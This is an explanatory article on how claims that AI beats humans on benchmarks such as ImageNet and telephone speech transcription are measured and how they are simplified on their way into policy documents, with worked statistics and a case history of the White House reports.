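# How claims of superhuman AI performance travel from benchmarks into policy

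## What a superhuman claim is and how it reaches policymakers

Since about 2015, researchers and companies have regularly announced that an artificial intelligence (AI) system did better than people on a test of some skill, such as recognising photographs, transcribing telephone calls, reading chest X-rays, answering law exams or writing software. Governments and their advisers have repeated these announcements in reports on the economy, workforce plans, forecasts and, more recently, decisions to restrict particular AI models. Some claims proved weaker when other researchers re-examined them. Others were correct but did not support the conclusions people drew from them. In some cases, the technology improved faster than sceptics expected.

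### A test for wheat rust

Suppose a laboratory collects 400 photographs of wheat leaves, half of them healthy and half infected with rust, a fungal disease. Two plant pathologists agree on a label for each photograph, and an AI system's answer counts as right when it matches the label. The laboratory now has a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that a benchmark is supposed to represent some task or ability.

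Five agronomy students then label 80 photographs each. They get 64, 68, 71, 73 and 76 right, which makes 352 out of 400, or 88%. This is the *human baseline*, the score that particular people obtained under particular conditions. An AI system gets 364 right, or 91%, though two of the five students scored higher than that. If the system had scored 88%, the laboratory could have claimed *human parity*, a score equal to the baseline. Because it scored higher, the laboratory can make a *superhuman claim*. This can be the narrow claim that the system scored three percentage points above the baseline, or the broad claim that AI detects crop disease better than people do.

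### Why chess is easier to judge

Chess skill can be measured from the results of games, without an answer key. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match, the games were the evidence. Chess ratings are also based on results. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the points in their games. Chess programs can play each other as many times as needed.

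In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines evaluating chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. Grandmasters could have done this for the early programs in 1970, and for decades their grades would have tracked real strength. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won.

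On the leaf test, the pathologists are in the same position as those grandmasters. If they mislabelled 20 of the 400 photographs, a flawless system would score 95%, because its 20 correct answers on those photographs would count as mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proposes a way round this. Suppose two labellers are each right with probability *p*, and that when one is right the other is at least as likely as usual to be right. Then both are right at least *p*² of the time. They agree whenever both are right, so *p*² cannot exceed their rate of agreement. Labellers who agree on 81% of items are therefore right at most 90% of the time. This gives an upper limit on the labellers' accuracy. The system's rate of agreement with the pooled labels gives a lower limit on its true accuracy, provided that where the pooled label is wrong, the system is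 more likely to give the correct answer than to repeat the error. If the system's lower limit is above the labellers' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average labeller.

By this standard, Xu and colleagues concluded that several language classifiers of the time were probably superhuman. The proviso is demanding, though, because a system that learned from the same labellers may also have learned their mistakes. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims about language understanding, found no real evidence that the systems of its day were better than people, or that people were still better than the systems.

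### From a test score to a job

A ministry of agriculture wants to know whether the system could take over from field inspectors, not how well it does on photographs. The result "the system beat humans on test T" supports the claim "the system does job J better than people" only when four conditions hold.

**A fair and representative human baseline.** Students' scores may not show how well inspectors would do, and someone labelling 80 photographs in a row for a flat fee may not try very hard. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a 2023 study that took 195 exchanges from a Reddit forum where doctors answer strangers' questions, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the doctors'. Forum posts are a poor guide to how well the same doctors would answer a patient in person.

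Readers often cannot check how the human score behind a superhuman claim was measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for systems that handle images and text. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one gave a time limit for the people who took the test. Even the famous human error rate for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, came from one practised annotator. Reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) now call for developers to state how uncertain the human score is and how the human test differed from the machine's.

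**A difference larger than sampling error.** Another 400 photographs from the same fields would give slightly different scores. The standard error of a score *s* on *n* items is √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), and for the gap between two scores the two terms add under the root:

√(0.91 × 0.09/400 + 0.88 × 0.12/400) ≈ 0.022

The standard error is 2.2 percentage points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, a gap has to exceed 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4.2 points, and the system leads by only 3. With 2,000 photographs and the same percentages, the threshold would fall to 1.9 points and the lead would be significant. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for the claim, because it ignores the element of chance in which five students were chosen, and their scores ran from 80% to 95%. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks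 for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when scores are so high that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five models on each of 60 language benchmarks. It used the formula above, but by default replaced *n* with its square root so that very large tests would not dominate. This change makes the margins much wider. On the paper's index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Saturation is different from passing the human baseline, because a benchmark can still separate systems long after all of them have passed that baseline.

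**Construct validity** is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. If the laboratory had photographed its infected leaves in a greenhouse and its healthy ones outdoors, a system could score well by looking at the background. Usually the problem is less obvious. Developers have cited high scores on GPQA, a respected benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions, as evidence of scientific reasoning. Even experts with doctorates score only about 65% on it. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, conclude that such scores mostly support a smaller claim, that a system can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A test that works for people may also fail for other test-takers. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because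 it cannot read.

*Contamination*, the presence of test items or close relatives of them in a system's training data, damages construct validity because part of the score then reflects memory. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' results on original and paraphrased questions. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored about 19 points higher on the original wording, after a correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases. Among 47 public models, however, the two versions produced almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.997. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises scores broadly but seldom changes which model is ahead. This is much more reassuring for choosing between models than for comparing them with people, because the human baseline does not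 rise with the models' scores, and a shared inflation of four or five points could lift all of them above it.

The size of the inflation in practice is harder to estimate. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so that each referred to its topic indirectly. Average accuracy across six models fell by 7.0 points. But rewording can also make a question harder, so some of that drop may not be due to memorization. On one of the benchmarks that Xiao and Cheng studied, models that had seen no leaked questions lost about 21 points on the paraphrases.

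**Little distribution shift.** *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it is used on. Field photographs contain mud, shadow and other diseases. The share of infected leaves also changes, and this alone can make a good test score misleading. Half the leaves in the test had rust. Suppose that in a real field only 20 leaves in 1,000 have it, and that the system still makes errors on 9% of both infected and healthy leaves. It will catch about 18 of the infected leaves and raise about 88 false alarms, so roughly five alarms in six will be wrong. The best protection is to test on the real task, but according to Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

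### Performance and competence

The last two conditions rest on a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates what a system knows, its competence, from what it does when tested, its performance. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They have some understanding of falling, but their clumsy hands hide it. A failure can also reflect a real lack of competence. Psychologists taught a chimpanzee called Nim sign language, in case only his vocal tract kept him from speaking, and he still did not acquire its grammar.

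Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fair: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. The second helped explain why image classifiers confidently called certain patterns of visual noise a "crossword puzzle" or an "armadillo", which people found bizarre. When experimenters made people choose from the same short list of labels, their choices agreed with the machine's more often than chance would predict. However, the image networks of the time stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and none of the three adjustments explained that failure away.

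A score can therefore understate a system's competence or, as with the greenhouse backgrounds, overstate it. Burden proposes that evaluators describe the ability itself. For a system that solves mazes, they would report the largest maze it can reliably solve, which, unlike the percentage solved, doesn't depend on which mazes the tester picked. For the leaf system, they would report the faintest infection it can reliably detect.

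LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, are more pessimistic and doubt that many human–machine comparisons are coherent. They point out that a doctor reading an X-ray gives a yes or a no, while a diagnostic system gives a degree of confidence, and its errors depend on where someone sets the cut-off. Testers can greatly reduce this difficulty by fixing the cut-off before the test.

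### The route to a decision

A claim usually passes through several hands before it reaches a minister. The wheat example might go like this:

| Step | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 364 of 400 photographs right, against 352 for five students | Nothing yet |
| Paper title | "Superhuman detection of wheat rust" | The number of people, their training, the margin of error |
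| Company announcement and press | "AI beats experts at spotting crop disease" | The name and limits of the benchmark; the students have become experts |
| Summary report or chart | A curve that rises past a line marked "human" | The spread among the people, and any doubts raised since |
| Policy document | "AI now outperforms people in plant diagnosis" | The original paper and its date |
| Decision | Train fewer field inspectors | The difference between labelling photographs and inspecting a field |

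A claim can become misleading on its way to policymakers without anyone lying, because each writer shortens what the previous one wrote and drops the qualifications. This starts in the research literature. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that evaluate AI, estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state a conclusion about AI or LLMs as a class, even though the study tested a specific model set up in a specific way. A school buying software then hears that "AI shows promise in tutoring."

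Companies have a commercial reason to generalize from benchmark results, and Salaudeen and colleagues describe a pattern of narrow tests followed by sweeping claims about "reasoning" or "understanding". Practitioners seem to read the scores more modestly. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study based on interviews with 19 people who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them, found that they treated scores as a signal of relative differences between models. A superhuman claim, however, depends on the absolute score.

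Policymakers are most likely to encounter the claim in summary reports, and careful ones include caveats about their limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, describes reviews like itself as static snapshots of a fast-moving field and warns that benchmarks often fail to predict real-world performance. A chart has little room for such warnings. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how much a score reveals depends on the benchmark's age, how much of it has appeared in training data, and its mix of easy and hard items, none of which is visible when a dozen benchmarks share one axis and one line for human performance.

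### What policy does with the claim

In *illustrative use*, a policy document cites a superhuman claim as an example of progress. In *planning use*, the claim is an input to a forecast or a plan, such as how many inspectors to train over the next ten years. In *trigger use*, the claim is grounds for a binding action. An error does more harm in each use than in the one before. It misleads readers in illustrative use, commits money and careers for years in planning use, and immediately imposes or withholds a legal restriction in trigger use. Trigger use already has a basis in law. Eriksson and colleagues point to Article 51 and Annex XIII of the European Union's AI Act, under which benchmarks help to decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

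Salaudeen and colleagues warn that errors can create false security about unsafe systems and also lead to needless restrictions on safe ones. Negative claims can reach policymakers by the same route shown in the table. In an example from *Frontier Lag*, a clinician reads in a procurement report that "LLMs fail at ECG interpretation", when the underlying study tested one model in one configuration. Even a real advance can look like a failure. Manheim describes a system that finds cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see it. The finding is wrong according to the answer key, and unless somebody checks on the patient a year later, the system is rated worse than the doctors. In the wheat example, if the system really does spot rust a week before the inspectors, a ministry that dismisses the claim as another inflated benchmark will lose part of the harvest. Dismissing a true claim that a model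 can help someone build a weapon could do far more harm.

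## Image classification: ImageNet and the White House reports

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which used 1,000 of those categories. Some are everyday things such as "restaurant" and "water bottle", and 118 are breeds of dog. Every team trained its system on the same 1.2 million photographs, then used it to label the same test photographs without seeing the official labels. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In between, it dropped below 5.1%, which three White House documents later presented as the human error rate, although it was the error rate of one man.

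The competition ranked systems by *top-5 error*, the share of photographs whose official label was not among the system's five guesses. Systems got five guesses because each photograph had only one official label but could show several things. A picture of a desk, for example, might also contain a screen, a mouse and a coffee mug. *Top-1 error* is stricter because it allows the system only one guess.

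### Where the 5% came from

The human figure comes from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account of the competition. The researchers built a web page that showed a test photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and the labeller selected five categories. Untrained people do badly, mostly because they don't know the right category is on the list, so the researchers relied on people who had practised.

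Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 from the test set, at roughly one a minute. He got 76 wrong, or 5.1%. A second annotator practised on 100 photographs and got 31 of 258 wrong, or 12.0%. Nearly half of those 31 mistakes came from overlooking the correct category.

GoogLeNet, the Google system that won in 2014, made errors on 6.8% of Karpathy's 1,500 photographs. This was 1.7 percentage points more than Karpathy's own error rate, a statistically significant difference (one-sided p = 0.022). The study concluded that a trained person could still beat the best machine, but predicted that people would keep that lead only with "significant effort, expertise, and time".

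Karpathy and GoogLeNet made different kinds of mistakes. About 37% of Karpathy's errors were confusions between similar breeds or species, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and with colour-filtered photographs. None of Karpathy's errors came from an object being small or thin, and only one involved a filtered photograph.

The date when machines overtook people depends heavily on which human score is used. The 2013 winner, with an error rate of 11.7%, had already beaten the second annotator, but no winner beat Karpathy's score until 2015. On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, both were wrong only 2.4% of the time, and no winner had an error rate below that until 2017. This last comparison overstates human performance because it assumes that somebody always knows which annotator to believe, but it shows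 that the annotators' mistakes had little overlap. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, an analysis by the forecasting group AI Impacts, puts the crossing between 2012 and 2015 and cites the same study.

### A lead of two photographs

In February 2015 four Microsoft researchers published *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He et al., 2015). The paper reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the 100,000 test photographs, using the combined answers of six neural networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on a separate set of photographs, which is higher than Karpathy's. A Google team reported 4.82% in the same month.

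The formula for the standard error gives the uncertainty in Karpathy's score:

√(0.051 × 0.949/1500) ≈ 0.0057

Karpathy's error rate has a 95% margin of error of 1.1 percentage points (1.96 standard errors), so the interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. The machine's margin was 0.13 points, because it had labelled 100,000 photographs. Its lead over Karpathy was 0.16 points, about a seventh of what statistical significance would have required. If he had made 74 mistakes instead of 76, his error rate would have been lower than the machine's. Russakovsky's team also found that about five of the 1,500 photographs had the wrong official label. The February result was therefore not evidence that the machine was better than even one person on this test.

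Later in 2015, ResNet, the next system from the same Microsoft group, won that year's competition with an error rate of 3.57%. This was 1.5 percentage points lower than Karpathy's, a gap larger than the margin of error. From then on, the narrow claim that a machine had beaten this annotator under the top-5 rule was sound.

Kaiming He and colleagues were more careful in the text of their paper than in its subtitle. They said the human figure came from one trained annotator who labelled 1,500 photographs, though they did not mention the second annotator. They also wrote that a better score on this dataset did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. Their system missed 49% of the letter openers, and some of its mistakes were on images that people find easy.

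### Three White House documents

The claim reached the US government in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 12, 2016. In the cover letter, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines already did better than people at "certain specific tasks", and gave "some aspects of image recognition" as an example.

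The report itself gave error rates for a popular image recognition challenge, which a footnote identified as ImageNet. The best AI result had fallen from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with a human error rate of 5 percent "according to one error measure". Neither the sentence nor the footnote mentioned that the 5 percent came from one person. The example was illustrative, meant to show that progress had surprised the experts. It was also fair, because the Council used the 2015 winner's score rather than the 4.94 percent.

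Three pages later, the National Science and Technology Council also warned that even the best models "can fail in unpredictable ways", and cited the noise images that classifiers label as objects with high confidence. In another footnote, it said that extrapolating from success at one task to a much broader range of abilities is "tempting but incorrect".

Recommendations 10 to 12 dealt with tracking progress. Recommendation 10 was for the Council's subcommittee on machine learning and AI to monitor developments, report regularly to senior officials, especially on milestones, and revise its list of milestones as expert opinion changed. Recommendation 11 was for the government to watch for milestones in other countries, and Recommendation 12 was for industry to keep the government informed, including about milestones it expected to reach soon.

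The milestones that researchers had suggested to the Council included a single method that could do the work of several existing ones and a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. The most common technical suggestion was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned on one task to pick up another quickly. These milestones were quite unlike an ImageNet score. The case for monitoring was based on expert surveys and the poor record of technology forecasts, not on ImageNet. Leaving ImageNet out was sensible, because a system can pass a human baseline on a fixed list of categories without becoming more general.

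*Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), from the Executive Office of the President, followed ten weeks later, in December. Its cover letter reused much of the October letter with small changes. It replaced "certain specific tasks" with "certain tasks related to intelligence" and dropped "some" from "some aspects of image recognition". It also changed "very unlikely" to "unlikely" in the prediction about machines matching people's general intelligence within 20 years. Each change slightly strengthened the claims about machines, while the ImageNet figures stayed the same.

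The December report repeated those figures and the hedge about one error measure. It added that such progress might allow the automation of "workplace tasks that require image understanding", and that progress on other AI challenges "will drive similar economic changes". The claim thus began to move from illustration towards use in planning, in a report that recommended education and training policies. The report also quoted estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of jobs, but it did not present ImageNet as the basis for them.

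Still, nobody had supplied evidence that results on ImageNet would carry over to the workplace. Choosing five labels from a list is a small part of understanding an image, and Russakovsky and colleagues had ended their human study by leaving the comparison on "more complex image understanding tasks" to future research. The prediction about workplace tasks was a reasonable guess, and it was worded as a guess, with "may".

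The third document was *Adapting to Technological Change with Artificial Intelligence while Mitigating Cyber Threats*, the Council of Economic Advisers' chapter in the 2019 *Economic Report of the President*. Figure 7-1 showed the AI error rate falling below a line marked "Human". The accompanying text said that researchers' algorithms classify images "even more reliably than humans can do under certain conditions", although "savvy programmers" could still trick them. It referred readers to the AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, for more examples.

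The chart's sources are the ImageNet study and the Council's own calculations. A reader who looked up the study would have found that the human won. A band from 4.0% to 6.2% would have shown the evidence better than the line did. The machines of early 2015 would have fallen inside the band, and the winner later that year below it.

| Document | The people behind the human score | Limits of the task | Machine failures |
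|---|---|---|---|
| Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014 | Two annotators, with their training and sample sizes | 1,000 categories, top-5 rule | A detailed breakdown |
| He and colleagues, February 2015 | One annotator, 1,500 photographs | One dataset, not vision in general | Examples, with error rates |
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Not given with the figures | Some aspects of recognition, one error measure | General warning and the noise example |
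| Executive Office of the President, December 2016 | Not given with the figures | Aspects of recognition, one error measure | None next to the figures |
| Council of Economic Advisers, 2019 | Not given with the chart | "Certain conditions", unspecified | A clause about trickery |

The first government document to repeat the claim left out the information about the people. The documents all kept some caution about the task, but by 2019 it was too vague for a reader to act on.

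### New photographs and five trained labellers

In 2019, the same year as the chart, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the machines' scores would hold up on new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they repeated ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from about the same years on Flickr, the image-sharing site that ImageNet had used. Online workers checked the photographs under the original instructions, and the researchers then drew a new test set of 10,000.

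Every system did worse on it. The best system's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. The top-5 drop was equivalent to about five years of progress.

Chance could not explain this, since with 10,000 photographs the margin of error is at most about one point. A more worrying possibility was that developers had spent years tuning their systems to the old test. In that case the newest systems, which had the most tuning behind them, should have lost the most, but they lost the least. The top-1 results followed a simple line:

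new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A system that scored 60% on the old photographs would therefore lose 13.6 points on the new ones, and one that scored 80% would lose 11.4. The systems' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that the systems performed poorly under even a small distribution shift. The systems' progress over the decade was real, but their scores depended on details of how people had selected the photographs.

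Nobody yet knew whether people would also find the new photographs harder, so Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested themselves in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Three of them first spent three months marking each of 182,597 answers that 72 systems had given for about 40,000 photographs as right or wrong. A photograph could now have several correct labels, and 18.2% of the photographs from the original set did.

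Five of the authors then trained on 3,000 other photographs, wrote notes on how to recognise 431 of the categories, and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds. Over 28 days each of them labelled 2,000 photographs, half from the original set and half from the new one, with one guess per photograph. The median time for the whole task was 36 hours. Their accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

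| | Original, all | New, all | Original, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Best system of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

On the original photographs, the best system beat two of the five people and came close to a third. On the new ones, all five people beat it, because their scores changed by less than a point while the system's fell by 5.9 points. The system was weak on everyday objects, while the people had the most trouble with animals. Of the ten photographs that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

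Shankar and colleagues also found that all five labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the systems of early 2015, so on this measure the first claim of superhuman performance was wrong. The top-5 rule partly explains the error. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, and a system that cannot tell them apart can name all five and always be marked right. For the 72 systems, top-5 accuracy was typically 7.4 points higher than accuracy under the new marking, while top-1 accuracy was typically 8.9 points lower, which suggests that top-1 understated how accurate the systems were.

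An obvious objection to this study is that three of the people tested had also worked on the answer key. Those three stayed away from the data for six months, and the final review mixed human and machine answers. Labellers D and E had never seen the test photographs, and E got the highest score. The study is good evidence of what dedicated people can do after weeks of preparation, but much weaker evidence of the accuracy an employer would get from ordinary staff. The machines would look better in that comparison.

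Part of the drop on the new photographs may occur because some of them have more than one valid label. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), which relabelled the photographs, found that systems consistently had higher top-1 accuracy on those with only one valid label. But the study by Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label as correct, and all the systems still lost between 5 and 8 points.

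### Errors in the answer key

ImageNet's official labels began as search terms. The creators searched the web for, say, "whippet dog" and showed the results to online workers, who ticked the photographs that contained a whippet. The workers did not know the other 999 categories, so they had little reason to reject a photograph of a similar breed.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked new annotators to choose among several plausible labels for 10,000 of the photographs. Of these, 2,156 contained objects from at least two categories, and in 650 of them most annotators thought the main object was something other than the official label. The systems still gave the official label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, annotators might choose "military uniform" for a photograph officially labelled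 "pickelhaube", the spiked Prussian helmet. The systems had apparently learned that ImageNet tends to label such photographs by the helmet. This raises their test scores but has no value outside the test, and a person who had not studied the dataset would not know to do it.

Other errors in the official labels made the systems look less accurate than they were. Stock and Cisse (2017), two researchers at Facebook, had already concluded from experiments with human subjects that ImageNet scores vastly underestimated the accuracy of image classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues found that non-experts were largely unable to tell the systems' answers from the official labels, and often accepted an answer as valid even when it differed from the label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), another relabelling project, kept the official label wherever all its systems agreed with that label, which left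 24,889 of 50,000 photographs for people to check.

By 2022 the best systems made so few mistakes that experts could review every one. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined a large Google system that scored 96.3% when any valid label counted. The system had made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 photographs. A panel of five reviewed them and decided that 298 were correct, unclear or the fault of a bad label. In one case the system had answered "taxi" for what looked like an ordinary yellow car. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, searched for pictures of its taxis, and found that the system was right.

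The corrections raised the system's score to 97.9%, slightly above the 97.3% of the best human labeller two years earlier. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different numbers of photographs and because reviewing only a system's apparent mistakes can hardly lower its score. Vasudevan and colleagues classed about 40% of the 378 remaining mistakes (roughly 150) as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the system labelled a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The system made major mistakes on fewer than one photograph in a hundred.

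### Image recognition in 2025 and 2026

The best systems had caught up with well-trained people on the original ImageNet task by 2020, and they have improved since. They would easily beat a tired or untrained person. ImageNet can no longer measure how far they are ahead of a careful expert, because its labels are not good enough.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's standard set of photographs and found that about 12% of the official labels were wrong. In 2014 the competition's organisers had estimated about 0.3%. A third of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Correcting the labels raised the top-1 accuracy of conventional classifiers by up to 1.2 points, and that of multimodal language models (chatbot-style systems that also accept images) by 5 to 6 points. The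 language models had probably scored lower on the old labels because they had not learned ImageNet's labelling conventions. Volkov and colleagues also observed that the best labels now come from people and language models working together, so neither is an obvious standard for judging the other.

Harder tests have the same problem. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of them have a wrong label. Many of the answers marked wrong on such a test are therefore not errors. For part of the collection, the estimate relies on one volunteer's judgement. Newer tests, in which systems answer questions about images, also do not settle how systems compare with people, because more than half of the reports in the *HumanVQA* audit gave no human baseline.

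The old figure is still in use. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, from September 2026, gives a trained human's error rate as about 5%, without mentioning how many humans were tested, and credits ResNet as the first system to beat it. AI researchers told governments in May 2024 that the ImageNet human baseline came from a single graduate student, in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the forerunner of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That was seven and a half years after the first White House report used the number, and nearly ten years after the original study disclosed that it was based on one annotator.

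## Speech recognition: the human parity claim of 2016

Within a week of the first White House report, in October 2016, Microsoft announced that its software could transcribe telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. Microsoft's human baseline was better than ImageNet's because it came from people doing their normal paid work. But when IBM repeated the measurement a few months later, its transcribers made fewer errors than Microsoft's, and the difference was large on one of the two test sets.

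### Counting wrong words

The standard score for a transcript is its *word error rate*. Scoring software lines the transcript up with a reference transcript and counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

In an example from *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025), a speaker says "please open the windows" and the system writes "open a window". That is one deletion and two substitutions in four words, an error rate of 75%. The rate can exceed 100% if a system adds enough extra words.

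Word error rate counts every error equally, whatever its effect on the meaning. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, a 2017 essay by the speech researcher Awni Hannun, illustrates this with the sentence "let's meet up Tuesday". A transcript that drops "up" keeps the meaning, while one that replaces "Tuesday" with "today" gives the wrong day, yet both have an error rate of 25%.

The reference transcript is also a problem. When people read a newspaper aloud, the printed text can serve as the reference, but for a conversation the only possible reference is another human transcript, which McGuire calls "somewhat circular". People mishear words and disagree about whether a mumbled sound was a word.

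### Two sets of telephone calls

In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) used a test that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had run in 2000. It has two parts, each with 40 speakers and more than 21,000 words. In the *Switchboard* part, strangers discuss a set topic, such as sports or politics. In the *CallHome* part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. CallHome is harder to transcribe because the speakers are more casual and share knowledge that an outsider lacks.

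Researchers had usually put the human error rate at 4%. Xiong and colleagues traced that number to a paper that cited only a "personal communication" for it, so they made their own measurement. Microsoft was already sending recordings to a commercial transcription company every week. One person at the company typed each transcript from scratch, and a second listened to the recording and corrected the transcript. One week Xiong's team included the test calls without telling the transcribers that those recordings were special.

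The professionals' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft announced that its system's error rate on Switchboard was also 5.9%. In a February 2017 revision of the paper, the system's error rates were 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome.

The revised paper said that the system "edges past the human benchmark". The system made about 21 fewer word errors than the transcription service on Switchboard and 65 fewer on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, a follow-up by two members of the Microsoft team, reported that these differences were not statistically significant. The results therefore supported a claim of parity with this transcription service, but not a claim of superhuman performance.

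The test conditions were mostly fair. The transcribers and the system received the same short clips, with one speaker at a time. This made voices easier to separate but left the transcribers without the other half of the conversation. That did not hurt the system, which did not use context from earlier clips. However, Stolcke and Droppo said the team had removed formatting differences from the human transcripts by trial and error, which improved the transcribers' score.

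### IBM's four transcribers

The 5.9% human error rate seemed high to researchers at IBM. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) commissioned a new measurement from Appen, a transcription company. Appen chose four native speakers of American English with good records and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Three transcribed all the calls independently, listening to the audio three or four times. The fourth, a senior transcriber, then checked their work. The first pass took 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings, or roughly 45 to 50 hours per person for 3.7 hours of audio.

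The word error rates from the two companies, in percent, were as follows:

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| Microsoft's system, revised figures | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, after checking | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, after checking | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, after checking | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

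Saon and colleagues took the best transcriber as the human baseline. By that standard, IBM's system was close to parity on Switchboard but had not reached it, and parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". Choosing the best of three people after seeing their scores makes humans look slightly better than they are. The three transcribers' average error rate, 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, would be a fairer figure for a careful transcriber. But using the average hardly changes the result on CallHome, where even the weakest transcriber's error rate was 2.5 percentage points lower than that of IBM's system.

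Much of the disagreement about CallHome came from missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that professionals might skip words they were unsure of, or might be rushed. Stolcke and Droppo gave another possible reason, which they had learned from the IBM team. IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, which would have helped them get used to a voice and work out unfamiliar names.

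Microsoft's figure is the better baseline for a company deciding whether to replace its transcription service with software, since the company should compare the software with that service, including its mistakes. IBM's figure is better for judging whether a machine transcribes as well as people can. Stolcke and Droppo asked "where to draw the line on human effort", noting that even IBM's transcribers could have done better by conferring.

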